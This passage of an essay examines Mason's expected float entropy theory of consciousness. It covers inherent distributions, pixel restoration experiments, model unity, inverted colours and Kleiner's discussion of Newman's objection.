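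The two explanations agree about this chip, but they can disagree about others. Suppose that a fault keeps each of five photodiodes dark 90 per cent of the time, independently of the rest. If R is 1 for every pair of photodiodes and U is 0 between dark and light, efe is 2.17 bits out of 5. If all these strengths are one half instead, efe is 4.91 bits. Without the fault, no choice of tables could give an efe below 3.77 bits. The faulty photodiodes still don't interact, so IIT excludes them. They may well meet Mason's condition, because the bias belongs to the photodiodes themselves and some relations fit it far better than others. Mason therefore can't rely on the condition to exclude systems whose parts are independent, although it could still be a necessary condition.

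### What makes a distribution inherent

The camera poses a more direct problem, because the photographs that produced Mason's long left tail are the output of camera chips. If we treated a chip's usual states as its typical data, the chip would pass that part of the test. His verdict on the chip therefore depends entirely on the word "inherent".

Mason treats cameras and brains differently because a brain learns its bias from the world and keeps it. As he noted in *Model Unity and the Unity of Consciousness*, the bias in the photographs also comes from regularities in the world, but the states of a camera shown only random light would lose their bias at once. A brain goes on having organised experiences when the eyes are closed, as in dreams.

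Keeping a bias isn't enough to contribute to consciousness, because a stack of compact discs also keeps its contents. Mason discussed this case in 2019. Someone may associate the discs because they are in one stack, but he called this association circumstantial and not internal to any system. He compared a television to a flicker book, which is much like a stack of pictures. The brain, by contrast, is a highly interconnected network that "will snap to a state" when a stimulus arrives, because of its bias and what it has learned. He seems to require a single system whose own connections make some states more likely than others.

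The 2016 paper gives a rough way to measure this. For a mechanism that follows fixed rules, one can estimate a state's probability as the fraction of all states that lead to it. Suppose two nodes both copy the first node at every step. Then 00 and 01 lead to 00, while 10 and 11 lead to 11, so 00 and 11 each get a probability of one half and the other two states get zero. The bias in this example comes from the connections alone. Mason added that a rigorous treatment would need the theory of Markov chains, which describes systems that move from state to state with fixed probabilities.

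This method brings Mason close to IIT because it gives every starting state equal weight. Albantakis and colleagues also insist on equal weights when they measure information, and they reject observed probabilities because these reflect the perspective of an outside observer. Mason's photograph tests, however, use observed frequencies throughout. Equal weights and observed frequencies can give different answers for the same brain, since the states we observe depend on what the person has been looking at as well as on the brain's connections.

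In 2019 Mason suggested that IIT might supply the missing criterion. A high value of Φ, IIT's measure of integrated information for a whole system, might indicate that a distribution is inherent. If so, the camera chip would fail the criterion because it lacks causal integration. IIT would then determine which systems qualify, and float entropy would describe the content of their experience.

Mason left the question open. He argued that, without answering it, we can still extract relations from data and accept his theory as an account of the content of consciousness wherever consciousness is present. But the choice of distribution affects the content too. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* points out that the theory derives R and U from the probabilities alone, so linking R and U to experience may depend on how we interpret the probabilities for a brain. Mason expects the probabilities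 to change between waking, deep sleep and dreaming. To apply the theory to a real brain, a researcher would have to decide which periods to sample together, and different decisions could lead to different relations.

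## What the later theory kept, added and left unanswered

### Filling in missing pixels

By 2019 Mason was calling his theory expected float entropy minimisation. In *From Learning to Consciousness*, he treated the minimisation as a way of learning. If the tables R and U capture how the parts of a picture are related, they should help restore a picture with parts missing, much as the brain fills in gaps in what we see.

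He sampled 600 photographs at nine points in a three-by-three grid, using four shades of grey. He used 400 of the photographs to find the best tables for five of the points, then extended these to all nine by symmetry. In each of the other 200, he deleted the shades of four randomly chosen points and filled the gaps with whichever of the 256 possible combinations of greys had the lowest float entropy.

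On average, this restored 2.65 of the four points correctly. It got all four right in 35 per cent of the photographs and none in 7.5 per cent. Choosing each point's most common shade restored 1.4 on average, and guessing would restore 1. The tables clearly contain useful information, but the most common shade is a weak baseline because it ignores the five visible points. Copying the nearest visible point would be a stronger baseline, since neighbouring points usually match.

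Mason also trained a small neural network on the same task. On average, it got 8.13 of the nine points right, compared with 7.65 for his method (the five visible points plus 2.65). These averages don't settle which is better at filling gaps. The network's average covers all 600 photographs, including the 400 it was trained on, while Mason's covers only the 200 he had held back. If the network averaged 8.37 or more on its training photographs, it scored no better than Mason's method on the rest. But the network was at a disadvantage because it had to reproduce all nine points and could get the visible ones wrong, while Mason's method can't get those wrong.

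Mason's restored pictures are also more regular than real ones, because his method always chooses the best fit. With the learned tables, the 200 original samples have an efe of about 8.6 bits, compared with about 8.5 for the network's versions and about 6.5 for Mason's.

The results are consistent with a close connection between learning by association and consciousness, as Mason thought. But the network also filled the gaps, without any tables of similarity, so success at this task can't show that the relations in R and U are the ones we experience.

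### From splitting a system to model unity

Mason also asked in the 2016 paper where one system ends and another begins. His examples were the visual and auditory parts of one brain and, more obviously, the brains of two people. He proposed finding the lowest efe for each part separately and adding the results. If the total is well above the lowest efe of the whole, it makes sense to treat the parts as one system, and if it is lower, as several.

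Mason found it hard to construct a small system that is better split. His one example has four nodes, and the first two are statistically independent of the last two. The lowest efe is more than 3 bits for the whole system and 2.8 bits for the two halves together. The system has three node states, but each half uses only two of them, and the 2.8 total leaves out the unused state in each half. If both halves kept all three states, the total would be 3.32 bits. Mason reported only that the figure for the whole exceeds 3 bits, so we can't tell whether the halves would still have the lower total.

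In *Model Unity and the Unity of Consciousness*, he turned the test into a definition. For any way of dividing a system into parts,

μ = (sum of the lowest efe values of the parts) − (lowest efe of the whole).

M is the smallest value of μ over all possible divisions. A system has model unity if M is zero or more, which means that no set of separate tables does better than a single pair, R and U, across the whole system. A single pair can do better because it includes the strengths between the parts, but it can do worse because the parts may need different tables and the strengths between unrelated parts may only hinder it.

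Mason tested four systems of six nodes and four greys, with the nodes in two rows of three. Six nodes can be divided in 202 ways.

| System | Lowest efe of the whole | Best total for separate parts | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rows from the same photograph | 5.53 | 5.97 | 0.441 |
| Independent rows ("Alice and Bob") | 6.61 | 6.06 | −0.545 |
| Rows from different photographs | 6.73 | 6.14 | −0.592 |
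| The same, with the greys of one row permuted | 7.31 | 6.14 | −1.170 |

To make Alice and Bob fully independent, Mason paired each of 200 samples of the top row with each of 200 samples of the bottom row, which gave 40,000 system states. In the last three systems, the best division was into the two rows, as he expected. He suggested that the first result corresponds to the unity of the visual field, and the second to the fact that different people don't share one consciousness.

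The sign of M agrees with intuition in all four cases, but its size is hard to interpret. For two fair coins tossed separately, the lowest efe for the pair is 1.5 bits, as in the unbiased two-node system described earlier. A single coin is related only to itself, so its two states tie and its efe is 1 bit. The efes of the two coins total 2 bits, so M is 0.5. The definition therefore gives two unconnected coins model unity, and a higher M than six points from one photograph.

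Mason knew that very small systems are a problem. He noted that systems of four nodes usually have model unity, because their parts have too few relations to do well alone. He found that six nodes made a big difference and left larger systems to future research. It isn't yet clear that zero is the right dividing line at every size.

The last two rows of the table show that M depends partly on whether the parts use the same code. Permuting the greys in one row doesn't change how strongly that row depends on the other, yet M falls from −0.592 to −1.170. If two neurons responded to the same light in opposite ways, one firing faster and the other more slowly, this would presumably count against their unity. Mason allowed that a refinement might reduce the effect, but he didn't expect one. He used the effect to explain why seeing differs from hearing, since the visual and auditory systems would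 need different tables.

That explanation changes his answer to the binding problem. In his first paper, one set of relations across the whole brain united the sight of the coffee cup with the sound of the radio. In *Model Unity and the Unity of Consciousness*, he expected sight and sound to have separate tables at the basic level, so only higher relations, between features such as objects and sounds, could unite them. He cited the philosopher Wanja Wiese, who observed that sounds don't join sights as seamlessly as the two halves of the visual field join each other. This makes separate tables plausible, but Mason didn't calculate any of the higher relations needed to unite sight and sound.

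Mason proved that when a system lacks model unity, each part in its best division has it. But a group of nodes that has model unity on its own can still be split up in the best division of a larger system. He took this as a sign that the wider context may be important, not as an inconsistency. This is awkward for a theory of experience, because how a group of neurons contributes to experience could then depend on how much of its surroundings we include in the calculation.

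### The postulate behind the minimisation

In the 2021 paper, Mason also states the "fundamental postulate" on which the whole theory rests. The postulate is that if consciousness is an interpretation of a system's states, it is the interpretation with some form of minimum expected entropy. According to Mason, this interpretation gives an experience "free of unnecessary discontinuities" and preserves the regularities of the system's probable states.

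The word "expected" matters because the same interpretation has to apply to all the states. It makes the probable ones as smooth as possible, but improbable ones may be full of breaks. Mason pointed out that when we look at a Jackson Pollock painting, the geometry of our visual field doesn't rearrange itself to make the splashes smooth.

In a 2019 conference talk, Mason compared this with a standard construction in topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness and continuity. Given a collection of functions from a set of items into a space where closeness is already defined, the "initial topology" is the least detailed notion of closeness on the items that makes all the functions continuous. Mason's functions are the typical system states, each of which assigns a state to every node. The standard construction starts with closeness on the target space, but Mason's minimisation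 has to find closeness among both the nodes and their states, so that typical states are nearly continuous and arbitrary states are not.

None of this explains why experience should follow the interpretation with the lowest efe. Mason argued that a minimum is special and compared it with the principle of least action in physics. But other measures also have minima, which can favour different relations, as the failed Shannon-like sum did. The analogy therefore gives a reason to look at minima but doesn't show why efe is the right measure to minimise. Mason hoped that readers might come to find the postulate self-evident.

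Mason kept the long left tail as a condition in 2019, but by 2021 it was only one of several possible measures, alongside model unity, the efe value and the structure of the relations. He didn't publish an efe-histogram for any of the four systems he tested that year.

### Inverted colours

Even if the postulate is right, relations may not determine everything about an experience. Mason accepted in 2019 that his theory could explain the content of consciousness only up to relationship isomorphism. His main example goes back to John Locke. Alice and Bob use the same colour words, but each sees the inverse of the colours the other sees. If inversion preserves the strength of every similarity between colours, they will always agree about which colours look alike, and the theory can't distinguish their experiences.

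Mason also considered the possibility that Alice's own brain gives rise to several versions of her consciousness, some seeing inverted colours and some seeing the mirror image of the world. No version could discover the others, because switching between them would change the colours in her memories as well. He was following a common practice in mathematics of resolving an ambiguity by including all the possibilities. If the hypothesis is correct, he wrote, a theory up to isomorphism "may be the best science can do". The hypothesis requires an extra mind for every symmetry, and Alice could gather no evidence for or against it.

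How much ambiguity is left depends on how symmetrical the relations are. In *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* (2024), Johannes Kleiner questioned whether colours have the symmetry that inversion requires. He pointed to CIELAB, a standard map of colours that approximates how different they look to us. The map is very uneven, so inverting the colours would probably change how similar some of them look, and people's judgements would reveal the change.

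Mason's results support this for greys. Inverting the four greys would swap black with white and dark grey with light grey. For that to preserve the relations, black would have to be as close to light grey as white is to dark grey. In the 2019 table, the strengths of these two relations are 0.047 and 0.109. The difference is small, and the method determines strengths only to a limited resolution. But the relation between white and dark grey is the stronger one in all six tables for greys in photographs that Mason published from 2016 to 2021, although two of these tables come from the same data. Photographs may therefore contain enough information to tell light from dark by relations alone.

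### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more radical objection, which doesn't depend on symmetry. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the external world. Newman replied that any collection of things can have any given structure if there are enough of them. To a mathematician, a relation is just a set of pairs (or longer lists), and we can always put things into pairs.

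Kleiner applied this to experience in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*. Suppose a theory implies that a creature has four experiences related like the greys from black to white. We could arrange a toothache, the smell of coffee, a musical note and the colour red in the same order and assign them the same strengths. A relation with the required structure would then exist, in the mathematical sense. If that is all the theory requires, it implies only that the creature has four experiences.

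Kleiner named Mason's theory and IIT among the theories at risk. He argued that the problem arises when a theory is meant to apply beyond humans. With people, we can use language to point out which relation we mean, such as how alike two colours look, but we can't rely on this with an animal or a machine.

The objection applies to the step from the tables to experience in Mason's theory, wherever we have no independent way to say what the items in the tables are. Mason describes U as giving the perceived relations between colours, but nothing in the calculation is specific to colour. With an unfamiliar brain, the same table could just as well describe smells or sounds. The objection doesn't affect the first half of the theory, because which tables minimise efe is a definite fact about a system, and most tables don't.

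Kleiner discussed several replies:

- Holger Lyre, following Russell, holds that we are directly acquainted with some relations in space and time, because the sense organs carry them over into the brain. This might help with R, the geometry of the visual field. But it relies on the brain's links to the outside world, and Mason wanted the brain to determine its relations without an outside key.
- David Chalmers accepts only natural relations, which would rule out arbitrary lists of pairs. Kleiner objected that it is hard to say which relations are natural without already describing the world in more than structural terms.
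- William Seager concludes that experiences must have an intrinsic nature in addition to their relations. Mason could agree, since he claims to explain only relational content, but the theory would then leave out part of every experience.

Kleiner preferred to change what it takes for an experience to have a structure. A relation defined on paper counts only if something in the experience corresponds to it, such as the felt similarity of two shades of red. As experiences change, this feature must persist whenever the change preserves the relation and disappear whenever it doesn't. The arbitrary arrangement of toothache and coffee fails because no felt similarity persists and disappears with it.

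This is the most promising reply for Mason, because he already talks about felt similarity. But Kleiner proved that no feature of experience can meet the condition if no change preserves the relation. The four greys have six pairs, and in the 2019 table all six have different strengths, so any reshuffling of the greys changes the table. The table might still meet the condition if the strengths stand for experienced degrees of similarity, which can change along with the greys. Mason would then have to show that people experience such degrees.

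The two objections are therefore hard to answer together. The fewer symmetries the relations have, the less room there is for inverted colours, but Kleiner's answer to Newman needs relations with some symmetry. Kleiner allows that several relations could avoid this conflict if each has symmetries but they have none in common. Mason's multi-relational version, which adds relations between groups of nodes, might supply such relations.

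### Reception and the missing brain test

Kleiner sees early signs of a "structural turn" in consciousness research, in which researchers describe experiences with mathematical spaces instead of only asking whether someone is conscious of a stimulus. He counted at least 39 theories of consciousness, using a list that Mason had compiled. To the best of Kleiner's knowledge, only IIT and Mason's theory define spaces of experience.

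The same article criticises the popular assumption that a structure-preserving map connects experience to the brain. Kleiner argued that such a map explains little, because we have to know both structures before we can look for it. Mason's theory avoids this difficulty because the minimisation produces the relations from a system's probabilities. Different probabilities can produce different relations, so the theory predicts what would happen if the brain changed, which Kleiner expects of an explanation.

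A comparison with spaces that researchers have measured independently is missing. Psychologists build these spaces by asking people, for example, which of two colours looks more like a third. Kleiner called linking either theory to them "a next-level challenge". For Mason's theory, this would mean deriving U from recordings of someone's visual system and checking it against that person's judgements of similarity.

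Even a match would not explain why people's reports reflect what they experience. Kleiner (2024), in *Mathematical Approaches in the Scientific Study of Consciousness*, argued that a theory must explain this, as part of explaining why our measures of consciousness work, and found that virtually no existing theory does. Mason's theory doesn't either, because it derives relations from the probabilities of brain states without explaining how a person comes to say that two colours look alike.

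None of Mason's four papers from 2012 to 2021 analyses brain recordings. In 2019 Mason named lack of access to data on brain states as the main obstacle. He again suggested functional MRI, this time with voxels from layers of the visual cortex and possibly from the two main pathways that lead out of it. He warned that voxels are coarse and that their signal reflects blood flow rather than the states of neurons, so both the nodes and their repertoire would differ from those the theory needs.

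Computing time is another obstacle, as it was with the photographs. Thirty voxels with only two states each have about a billion possible states. At the speeds Mason gave in 2019, a single efe value for 400 scans would take one processor about twelve hours at best, and a search needs many values. The work is easy to divide among processors, but a search would still need a way to calculate or approximate efe with much less computation.
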